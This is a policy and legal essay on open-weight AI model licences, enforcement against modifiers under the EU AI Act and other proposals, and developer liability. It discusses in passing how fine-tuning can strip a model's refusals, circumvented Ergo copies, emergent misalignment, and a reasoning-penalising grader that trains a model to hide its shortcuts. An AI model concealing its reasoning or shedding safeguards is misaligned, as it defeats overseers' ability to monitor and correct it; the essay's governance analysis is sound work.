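RAIL licences vary considerably. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) compares the 25 clauses on use in an online tool for drafting these licences with the terms of several published ones. The BigScience, Llama and Gemma terms, for example, all have similar restrictions on defamation and harassment. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) argues for standard wording, because having many different licences confuses users and makes the licences less effective, while still allowing special terms in fields such as medicine.

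The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences come from ordinary software. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use. The licence grants broad rights, lists everything a redistributor must do, and does not require the recipient to accept anything. A developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a usage policy on its website therefore permits things in the licence that it forbids in the policy.

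### What the main releases carry

| Model | Licence | Safety limits on use | Commercial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot's own | None beyond obeying the law | Separate agreement for larger hosting businesses; very large products must display the name |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Modified MIT | None | Separate licence for any business that hosts models |
| Ergo (December 2026) | Amazon's own | Acceptable use policy | Separate contract for larger hosting businesses |
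| Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | None |
| Qwen models in wide use | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A usage policy outside the licence | None |
| DeepSeek models in wide use | Varies by model | On some models | Varies by model |

Moonshot and Mistral have added terms to the MIT licence, but these concern commercial use and attribution. Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the licence for Kimi K2, from July 2025, had one extra clause, which required products above a certain size to display the model's name. Moonshot added a second clause for K3. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Mistral has no revenue threshold and asks every model-hosting business to get a separate licence, according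 to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes broader terms from Amazon, which combine a hosting clause with the same $20 million threshold and an acceptable use policy that applies to everyone. The policy forbids fraud and attacks on other people's systems. It also requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users where Ergo contributes to important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law.

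Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. They report that Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen but does not mention it in the model cards, the documents that accompany each model. They also report that DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its full models, while its distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) carry the MIT licence plus the terms of whatever model they started from. But DeepSeek has not restricted all of its full models. It published the best-known one, R1, under the MIT licence in 2025.

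Whether safety restrictions are becoming rarer depends on what one counts. In the same sample of 500, 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences without use limits were losing share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. The newest releases suggest a reversal. Google moved Gemma from its own restrictive terms to Apache 2.0, which *Gemma 4* (2026) recommends for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Mistral and Moonshot restrict competitors but place few limits on other users. Amazon is the exception, and a few companies' choices in one year are not enough to establish a firm trend.

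### Terms on training

Most use restrictions would let a modifier train away all of a model's refusals, as long as nobody then used the model for a forbidden purpose. Some developers have tried to close this gap. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or enable functions that Meta has disabled. Amazon also forbids deliberately circumventing Ergo's safeguards.

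NVIDIA's Open Model License has had the strictest such clause. An earlier version automatically ended a user's rights if they bypassed, disabled or reduced the effectiveness of a safety guardrail in the model. The clause did not require intent, so read literally, it would have covered a firm that fine-tuned a model on its own documents and accidentally weakened the refusals. The October 2025 version allowed users to replace a guardrail with a substantially similar one appropriate to their use. This is probably the most sensible wording so far, because it lets users adapt the model but requires them to restore the protection.

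NVIDIA then left the clause out of its December 2025 licence for the Nemotron models and out of the general agreement it released in April (NVIDIA, 2026). Both also make the grant irrevocable, apart from a clause on patent and copyright lawsuits. Even the October version required distributors to supply a copy of the agreement only with the original model, not with derivative models.

All these clauses protect safeguards that already exist in the model. None of the licences from NVIDIA, Google or Moonshot limits which behaviour a modifier may reward or what a grader may read. A modifier who penalised a model's written reasoning would probably not breach Meta's or Amazon's terms either, unless they did it to defeat a safety measure. A developer could easily draft a clause restricting these choices, but the modifier runs the training in private, and an outsider who saw only the finished weights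 would struggle to prove which grader the modifier had used.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

An open-source licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying someone's program without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions. A person who ignores the conditions has no permission, so the owner can sue without showing that the person agreed to them. Chae and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US appeals court decision from 2008, in support of this reading.

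The argument may fail for weights, because copyright protects what a human author creates, whereas a training program sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues consider weights unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question. If they do not qualify, anyone may copy a published model without a licence, and the conditions lose their main legal support. Other rights might protect weights in some countries. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* considers database rights, which in the EU can protect the investment in a collection of data. Trade secret law does not protect weights once the developer has put them on a public website.

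Uncertainty about these rights has led the Linux Foundation to write a licence for models, OpenMDW, whose version 1.1 appeared in May 2026, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. LexBlog explains that it covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets together. OpenMDW is permissive, so it gives users every permission they might need, whichever of these rights turn out to exist. A developer that wants to restrict users must instead show that at least one of the rights exists.

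Otherwise the developer has to rely on contract, which requires agreement. Someone who clicks "accept" before downloading has plainly agreed. US courts are more doubtful about terms that users can read only by following a link, and Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble*, a 2014 appeals case, as an example. Almost four in five models in their sample referred to no use policy, so many users would have a good argument that they never had notice of one.

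Licence terms are harder still to enforce against someone who gets the model from a third party. In the earlier example, if the software firm sells its tuned Gemma to the bank without mentioning Google's restrictions, Google has a claim against the firm for breaking its promise, but a much weaker one against the bank, which never saw the terms. Google's statement that use counts as acceptance does not solve this, because a person cannot easily accept terms they have not heard of. The pass-on clause therefore works only as long as everyone in the chain obeys it, unless copyright or a similar right applies to the weights themselves.

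Even if the developer proves a breach, it can terminate the licence and demand deletion but has no way to check whether the model is still on a private computer. It can ask for damages, but contract damages usually compensate the claimant's own loss, and a developer that gave its model away loses little when somebody removes the model's refusals. In the United States, federal copyright law may also displace some state contract claims. Google's terms send all disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, which would be of little use against an anonymous modifier abroad. Commercial clauses are easier to enforce, because a hosting business with $20 million in revenue has an address and assets, and the developer can calculate the unpaid fee.

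By December 2024, users had repeatedly broken the terms of AI models, but developers had only suspended some accounts and had not sought damages or an injunction over these breaches. A more recent test is Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026. KIberblick reported the next day that versions with the safeguards circumvented were already circulating on Hugging Face, in breach of the licence.

Chae and colleagues accept that litigation is a poor tool here, but think licence terms can still be useful. A clear policy can shape what a community regards as acceptable, and it gives a hosting platform a stated reason to remove a model. Chae and colleagues would also require people to acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it. These hopes are reasonable, though they concede that nobody has yet measured whether such steps reduce misuse.

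### How often modifiers keep the licence

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licence labels on derivative models with those on the models they came from, across about 2 million models on Hugging Face with 162 licence types. Licences tended to drift from restrictive to permissive. The study found an ordering of the licences in which 84% of all changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences in that ordering were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL varieties, which restrict how models can be used and, in Gemma's case, explicitly require those restrictions to be passed on.

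*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licences further, from datasets to models and from models to the software repositories that use them. The last step had the largest losses:

| Licence on the model | Repositories that kept that type |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (derivatives must use the same licence) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licence with use restrictions | 0.4% |

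The study concludes that application developers treat models with complex restrictions as if they were simple permissive libraries. The 0.4% figure needs careful interpretation, however, because a programmer may put an MIT licence on their own code and have the program fetch a Llama model separately, in which case the MIT label does not cover the model. Some people who modify models have a similar excuse, because Google allows them to add their own terms as long as these do not conflict with Google's. Even so, someone who finds a tuned Gemma model marked "MIT" will reasonably assume that they may do anything with it.

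Longer chains give the terms more chances to disappear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of model downloads to models that had gone through at least two rounds of derivation. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats a model with a non-RAIL licence as a break in the chain if its parent had a RAIL licence. After such a break, even a conscientious modifier further down has no practical way to learn of the restrictions except by tracing the model's ancestry.

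### The open-source objection and the EU exemption

The Open Source Initiative maintains the best-known definition of open source, which does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids military use therefore does not qualify, however good the reason. Small additions can also raise doubts about whether a licence qualifies. When Kimi K2 appeared, a contributor to the Initiative's mailing list asked in *A new kind of badgeware license?* whether the duty to display the model's name was compatible with the definition, since some people had called it an extra restriction.

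This objection concerns more than the label. Chae and colleagues report criticism that use policies are fragmented and that private companies write them unilaterally. A user who combines several models may have to obey several differently worded lists of prohibited uses, and each company can decide for itself what counts as inappropriate. A large part of the appeal of ordinary open-source licences is that users do not have to check such lists.

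Supporters of use restrictions mostly reply that safety justifies departing from the open source definition. Contractor and colleagues value open sharing because it helps others replicate research and widens access to it, but they want to attach conditions. Chae and colleagues argue that explicit limits would reduce researchers' uncertainty about what they may legally do. They propose rewriting the Apache licence for models and attaching a standard use policy. This would resolve the conflict between the licence and the policy, but the licence would no longer be open source in the Initiative's sense, and the change would not make weights copyrightable.

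In the European Union, the choice of licence also affects a developer's regulatory duties. The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source general-purpose models from three duties. The European Commission explains that these providers need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a model needs a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public.

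Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo probably fail this condition, because some businesses must negotiate separate terms before using them commercially. RAIL and the old Gemma terms are harder to classify. They require no payment, but they do not allow every use, and the Commission's explanation does not address limits that a developer adopts for safety. The plain wording favours Apache and MIT. The Commission's guidelines on the Act are not legally binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter.

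The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The licence condition therefore matters mainly for smaller models, such as the Gemma 4 family, which goes up to 31 billion parameters. If the developer of such a model adds safety restrictions to its licence, it risks having to produce documentation that a competitor using plain Apache 2.0 can avoid.

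## The case for making the modifier responsible in law

Legislators could put a duty directly on anyone who modifies a released model. Unlike a licence, which binds only the people who have agreed to it, a statute applies to everyone within its reach, whether or not they have read it and whether or not copyright protects weights. A buyer two steps down the chain may never see a licence's terms.

The argument for making the modifier legally responsible starts with the modifier's control over the tuned model. The modifier picks the training data and the reward, decides what the model is for, and is usually the first person able to test it. The original developer may not know the tuned model exists. The argument is strongest for constraints on the training process. A rule like Google's, against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, has to bind whoever runs the training, and after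 release that is the modifier.

If the law places no duty on modifiers, there may be nobody responsible for some kinds of harm. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal study of the EU's AI Act, imagine an organisation that tunes a very capable model on hate speech from an internet forum. If the Act's safety duties fell only on original developers, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original developer did not do the tuning. Rules for original developers alone would also be easy to evade. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a company forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

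Other industries already regulate modifiers. Williams and colleagues give the example of aviation, where a company needs a supplemental type certificate to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft. The company must test how the winglets affect the whole aircraft, even if another company built it. Minor changes get lighter treatment. The comparison is useful, although an aircraft is much easier to find and inspect than a file of weights.

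### How modifiers raise risk

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model, either by fine-tuning it or by building software around it. Such a developer can raise risk, even without bad intent, by weakening the model's safeguards or making it more capable. For example, a security firm that trains a model to find flaws in its clients' software also makes the model better at finding flaws to exploit.

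Improving a model's capabilities can be surprisingly cheap. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others of techniques including fine-tuning, tool use and better prompting. The study estimated how much extra training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvements by training a larger model. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

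Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of tracing harm to a modification. They think it plausible that people used modified image models to make some of the deepfakes in the news, but they could not confirm it.

Modifiers may also lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. A firm may not have the original developer's safety tests, so it can easily miss accidental damage to a model's refusals. Modifiers of open-weight models are better placed than customers who tune a closed model through an API, because they have the weights and can repair any damage they find. But they still depend on the original developer to tell them how the model was trained and where it is fragile.

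### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

Regulating modifiers directly could mean requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model, replace damaged safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself, and well-meaning modifiers would know their legal duties. The drawback is the number of modifiers, which Williams and colleagues put in the thousands and growing when Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models. Compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. There might also be too few experts to prepare and check the safety assessments.

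A government could instead require original developers to guard against later modification. Developers might have to test what fine-tuning could do to a model, vet the people who tune it, or withdraw access from those who misuse it. The regulator would then have far fewer companies to supervise. However, Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models.

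The lightest option is to add no new regulation and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers. Negligence law can cover harms that legislators did not foresee. But claimants can use it only after the harm has occurred, and they may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused it.

They recommend that governments publish guidance now, watch for harm from modified models, and require original developers to consider later modification whenever those developers are regulated. They expect that some modifiers will eventually need legal duties of their own, but would wait for evidence before imposing them.

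They also sketch what those duties might look like. The rules would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated. The modifier must also have either significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had some other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. Such a reason could be a warning from the original developer, a large gain in performance on high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that new measures had dealt with it.

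This proposal would cover anyone who deliberately removes a model's refusals, however little computing power that takes. It would mostly exclude firms that damage the refusals by accident. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it would leave only guidance to prevent the accidents.

### The EU rule

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", meaning those who develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

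According to the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model, so a threshold set at a fixed amount of compute would have been harsher on people who modify large models.

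Many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fallback applies:

| Original model | Training compute that makes the modifier a provider |
|---|---|
| Compute known or possible to estimate | More than one third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | More than one third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24 |
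| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | More than one third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as its guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. The threshold for modifiers does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the developer's own later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model's life.

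For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed and which data it added, have a copyright policy for that data, and publish a summary of it. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act's open-source exemption also covers a modifier whose licence qualifies, and the Commission's guidelines allow such a licence to include proportionate safety restrictions.

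The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

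### Enforcement and later changes

The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

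Original developers have received most of the public attention so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This focus is unsurprising, because the Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that few modifications might currently meet its criterion.

The Commission's draft of April 2025 already contained the one-third figure, along with a second test for systemic risk. As Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would have become a provider if adding its compute to the original model's first took the total past 10^25 FLOP. This would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by splitting the training of a large model among themselves. The final version of the section on modifiers has no such test.

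Legislators have since amended the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, lists later dates for the rules on high-risk systems and a new prohibition on certain sexual content, but mentions no change to the treatment of modifiers. The Commission has said it may revise its approach as the technology and the market develop.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning falls below the threshold

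A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and releases it. The training took

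$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. A company now tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents, which takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{8}) = 4.8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The threshold is 50,000 times the compute the company used. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original number, to cross it. If it could not find out or estimate the original compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply, which is still about 7,000 times what it used.

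Deliberate attempts to restore dangerous knowledge also fall far short. The longest fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, which is about 0.06% of the original compute.

Training by reward is more likely to reach the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that all the training after pretraining may have made up 40% of the total compute for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. A modifier that did as much training on someone else's pretrained model would use two thirds of the original compute, twice the threshold. A few well-funded companies may therefore become providers as this kind of training grows, but hobbyists and ordinary businesses will not.

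### The objection from cheap safeguard removal

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Undoing a model's refusals can take only a handful of training examples, so someone could do this to an open-weight model, publish the result, and stay tens of thousands of times below the EU threshold. By contrast, a company that spent a third of the original compute teaching a model Finnish would become a provider and have to document its work. Williams and colleagues raise the same problem with compute thresholds in general, and add that modifiers could stop training just below the threshold.

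Defenders of the threshold can reply that it protects small firms. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. A modifier can calculate its compute before it starts, whereas a rule based on the finished model's capabilities would require testing first. This certainty matters a lot to a small firm that tunes a model every month. But protecting such firms is a reason to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, not the deliberate removal of safeguards.

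A better reply is to change the test. Williams and colleagues compare many possible criteria:

| Criterion | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap but risky changes |
| Change to safety features | Easy to measure and a fair guide to some risks | Ignores how large the change was |
| Data on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Targets the more dangerous kinds of tuning | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
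| Gain in capability | A good guide to some risks | Requires testing after the modification |
| Size of the modifier | Reaches those with most resources | A poor guide to risk |

The Commission may have some room to act without changing the rule. It calls the one-third figure only an indicative criterion, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals of a model with systemic risk could well count as such a change. But the FAQ states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. A modifier below that line would have a strong argument that the Commission had told it that it would not be treated as a provider, and only a court could settle the question.

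### Hacker and Holweg's test

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add an assessment of consequences. A modifier would first compare its compute with the one-third threshold, then carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of who the modified model could affect and how. It would be a provider if it exceeded the threshold, or if the review revealed a major new risk, however little compute it used.

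They considered a stricter rule that would count all fine-tuning as substantial until the modifier had tested the model thoroughly and shown that its risks had not changed. They accept that this fits the Act's risk-based logic, but think many small modifiers could not carry out the tests. Their proposal is a compromise between that rule and the Commission's.

Its results differ sharply from the Commission's:

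| Modification below one third of the original compute | Provider under Hacker and Holweg's test? |
|---|---|
| Light tuning on well-curated industrial data | Usually not |
| Tuning on hate speech or badly biased data | Yes |
| Changing the weights to remove refusals | Yes, if the scan shows a major increase in risk |
| Training by reward from human or AI feedback | Usually, unless testing shows that the risks are stable |

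The Act already makes someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system its provider, and a recital refers to the duties of those who fine-tune general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg conclude by analogy that someone who substantially modifies a model should become its provider too, though they acknowledge that the Act can also be read the other way.

The scan is the weak point. Hacker and Holweg show that the size of a dataset is an unreliable guide to risk by citing research on emergent misalignment, in which a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly. But because these changes are unexpected, a review of the data and the intended use could miss them too. The scan would probably catch the hate-speech chatbot, but it would be less reliable for a firm whose harmless-looking documents damaged the model's safeguards, unless the firm also ran tests.

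Hacker and Holweg propose that the modifier give the same tests to the original and the modified model and compare the results. If only the modified model produces a harmful output, the modification is the likely cause. Open weights make this comparison easier because anyone can keep a copy of the original. For small firms, they propose a lighter procedure of consequence scanning, established codes of conduct and standard documentation templates.

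They also want to reform the duties that follow. At present, a modifier either counts as a provider or has no duties under the Act's rules for models. Under their proposal, substantial modifications would require a risk evaluation before release, in proportion to the change, while minor ones would require only the scan, some documentation and ordinary care.

### Liability after harm

A modifier may have to pay compensation even if it never becomes a provider. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Hacker and Holweg explain that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. That person is liable for defects in the part they changed. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their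 data. National law covers other harms, such as defamation and discrimination.

Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial modification" should mean the same in both laws, so that every new provider under the AI Act is also a new manufacturer. This would simplify the law and, under their own test, reach the modifiers who create serious risks. But if courts then borrowed the Commission's one-third threshold, almost no modifier would count as a manufacturer, and people harmed by a modified model would have to rely on national negligence law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

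One advantage of making modifiers liable is that regulators do not have to predict which changes are dangerous. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its modified model, whatever threshold regulators set. Liability has less effect on a firm with few assets, and none on a modifier the victim cannot identify.

### A draft American statute

Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by an American AI policy writer, defines a developer more directly, as whoever decides the objectives of training or fine-tuning and carries out or directs the training or release. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, is the developer of the modified model. The draft sets no compute threshold, so the company in the worked example would qualify.

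The duties that come with being a developer would be narrow. Developers would have to publish a specification of how their language model should behave if it was designed mainly for children, or if they had at least 25 million monthly users and minors might foreseeably use their products. Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have to publish a safety framework. A two-person firm that tuned an open model into a children's tutor would therefore have to publish a specification, while someone who removed the same model's refusals for adult users would usually not have to publish anything.

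Ball's draft matters more for lawsuits. It says that a court hearing a case about harm from AI should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. Someone who tunes an open-weight model and runs it as a service plainly has this control. The draft leaves the burden of proof unchanged and creates no presumption of liability, so it would give courts more reason to hold the modifier responsible without requiring them to.

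Ball's definition would also protect modifiers from some regulation. For three years, states could not impose new duties in four areas (pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health) on how models are developed, trained, evaluated or released. Because the definition counts fine-tuners as developers, this would cover fine-tuning too. A state could not, for example, require companies that tune chatbots for emotional support to train them in a particular way, although it could still regulate how others deployed the chatbots.

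### Whether these rules limit what a modifier may train for

Most of them require a modifier to describe its training or assess the result, but leave it free to choose the training objective.

| Rule or proposal | What the modifier must do | Effect on its choice of objective |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule, most models | Document the change and the added data | None |
| EU rule, systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Indirect, if the objective creates such a risk |
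| Hacker and Holweg | Evaluate substantial changes before release | Indirect, through the evaluation and liability |
| Williams and colleagues | Register and show that the risk is acceptable | Indirect, but could block a dangerous change |
| Ball | Publish documents, if child-focused or very large | None |

Documentation still has some value, because a modifier that has to write down its data and methods may notice a mistake, and an investigator can later compare the record with the model. But a modifier could accurately describe a harmful objective and still comply with the rule the EU applies to most models.

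Legislators have restricted purposes directly in a few cases. According to the Yicai article, the amended AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual content without the consent of the person shown, since 2 December 2026. This prohibition covers systems, meaning a model and the software around it, and does not regulate training as such. Williams and colleagues cite a 2025 British bill that came closer to limiting training, because it would criminalise optimising an AI model to create child sexual abuse material. They also suggest that a law could forbid modifiers from fine-tuning on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

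These prohibitions work best where the objective is easy to name and has almost no legitimate use. A penalty on written reasoning is much harder to prohibit in this way. If a modifier trained Kimi K3 with a grader that penalises its reasoning, the EU would not treat them as a provider unless the training were enormous, and even a provider would have no specific duty to avoid penalising the reasoning. Under Hacker and Holweg's test, the modifier would probably have to evaluate the model, but the evaluation would reveal the damage only if it compared how often the original and modified models concealed their shortcuts.

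The proposal from Williams and colleagues is a better route. A warning from the original developer can give a modifier reason to believe that a change is too risky. If Moonshot warned in its documentation against penalising the model's reasoning, and K3 was a regulated model, a modifier who ignored the warning might have to register and justify the training. This would make the developer's advice close to a legal constraint on the training process, but it would still depend on a regulator learning about a private training run.

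### Foreign and anonymous modifiers

On paper, the AI Act applies to any company or individual, in any country, that places a model on the EU market as its provider. Uploading a model to a public repository from which Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the market, even if the download is free. If a group develops a model together, the group's coordinator is usually the provider.

The Act has two important gaps. It covers the supply of models "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who shares a tuned model for fun may fall outside it. It also applies to models placed on the market, so it would not normally cover a criminal who tunes a model and keeps it for private use. The Commission makes an exception for internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, but this seems intended for businesses. Ordinary criminal law would apply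 to any fraud or attack the criminal committed with the model, but not to the tuning itself.

The Act can also be hard to enforce where it applies. A foreign company with European customers has good reason to comply, because the Commission can fine it and restrict its model in the EU, but a foreign modifier with no European business can ignore the fine. Withdrawing the model from the EU market would leave existing copies in place.

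The duty is nearly useless when the modifier is anonymous. When someone uploads a model to a repository, the Commission treats the uploader, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. If the uploader is known only by a username and an email address, the authorities may have nobody to fine or question. A registration duty would help little, since someone who hides their identity to publish a model without refusals is unlikely to register it.

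The law has more effect when a tuned model enters a commercial product. A European company that builds an anonymous modifier's model into its own service may be the provider of the resulting AI system, with whatever duties the Act attaches to that system. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from the distribution and use of its model, a company that builds it into a product for the EU market also becomes the provider of the model. Such a company is identifiable and has customers, so it has good reason to ask where the model came from and what the last person to train it was trying to achieve.

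## The case for holding the releasing developer responsible

An anonymous modifier may be impossible to find, but the developer of the original model is usually well known, because training a frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware and companies announce their releases. The developer's last chance to withhold the model or offer it only through an API is just before publication. Supporters of this view therefore want the law to apply to the decision to publish. The developer would have to pass a test before release, or pay compensation if a foreseeable version of its model caused serious harm.

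The developer is also best placed to judge the danger, because it knows what went into the training data and can afford large tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, argues that smaller companies have little ability to test or fix a frontier model, yet developers use contracts to push liability onto them. Developers would also be easier to supervise, since only a few companies train models at the largest scale.

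This argument depends on the assumption that a developer, even if it can't control strangers, can foresee roughly what they will do, since the research on removing safeguards is public, and can prevent all of it by not publishing the model.

### Testing what others could make of a model

A developer that tests only the version it plans to release can easily underestimate how dangerous an open-weight model is. A model that refuses every dangerous question during testing may answer them a week later, once someone has removed its refusals. A better test measures what the model can do after someone skilled and well funded has trained it for a harmful purpose.

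OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, says the company promised to assess its open-weight model under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on severe risks, and then delayed the release over safety concerns. OpenAI published the test results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

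To simulate a hostile modifier, OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with closed and open-weight models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. Compared with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly but did not advance it substantially. Both results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

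The comparison with o3 is more useful because it gives some indication of how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Comparing a model with others already in circulation measures only what one more release would add. If ten successive releases each raised a test score by two points, every developer could truthfully report a marginal increase, even though the score had risen by twenty.

The result also goes out of date, because OpenAI estimated what a modifier could achieve with the methods of mid-2025, and people will still have the weights when better methods arrive. The test covered only two subjects, and OpenAI designed it, ran it and interpreted the results. Özcan and colleagues think the decision to delay could set an important precedent, but they note that the whole process was voluntary and had no external oversight.

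A capability test would also miss some of the accidents described earlier, such as a modifier using a grader that trains the model to hide its shortcuts. A developer could add a similar training run to its tests and measure how quickly the model stops mentioning its shortcuts. Modifiers would then at least know how easily the model loses that habit.

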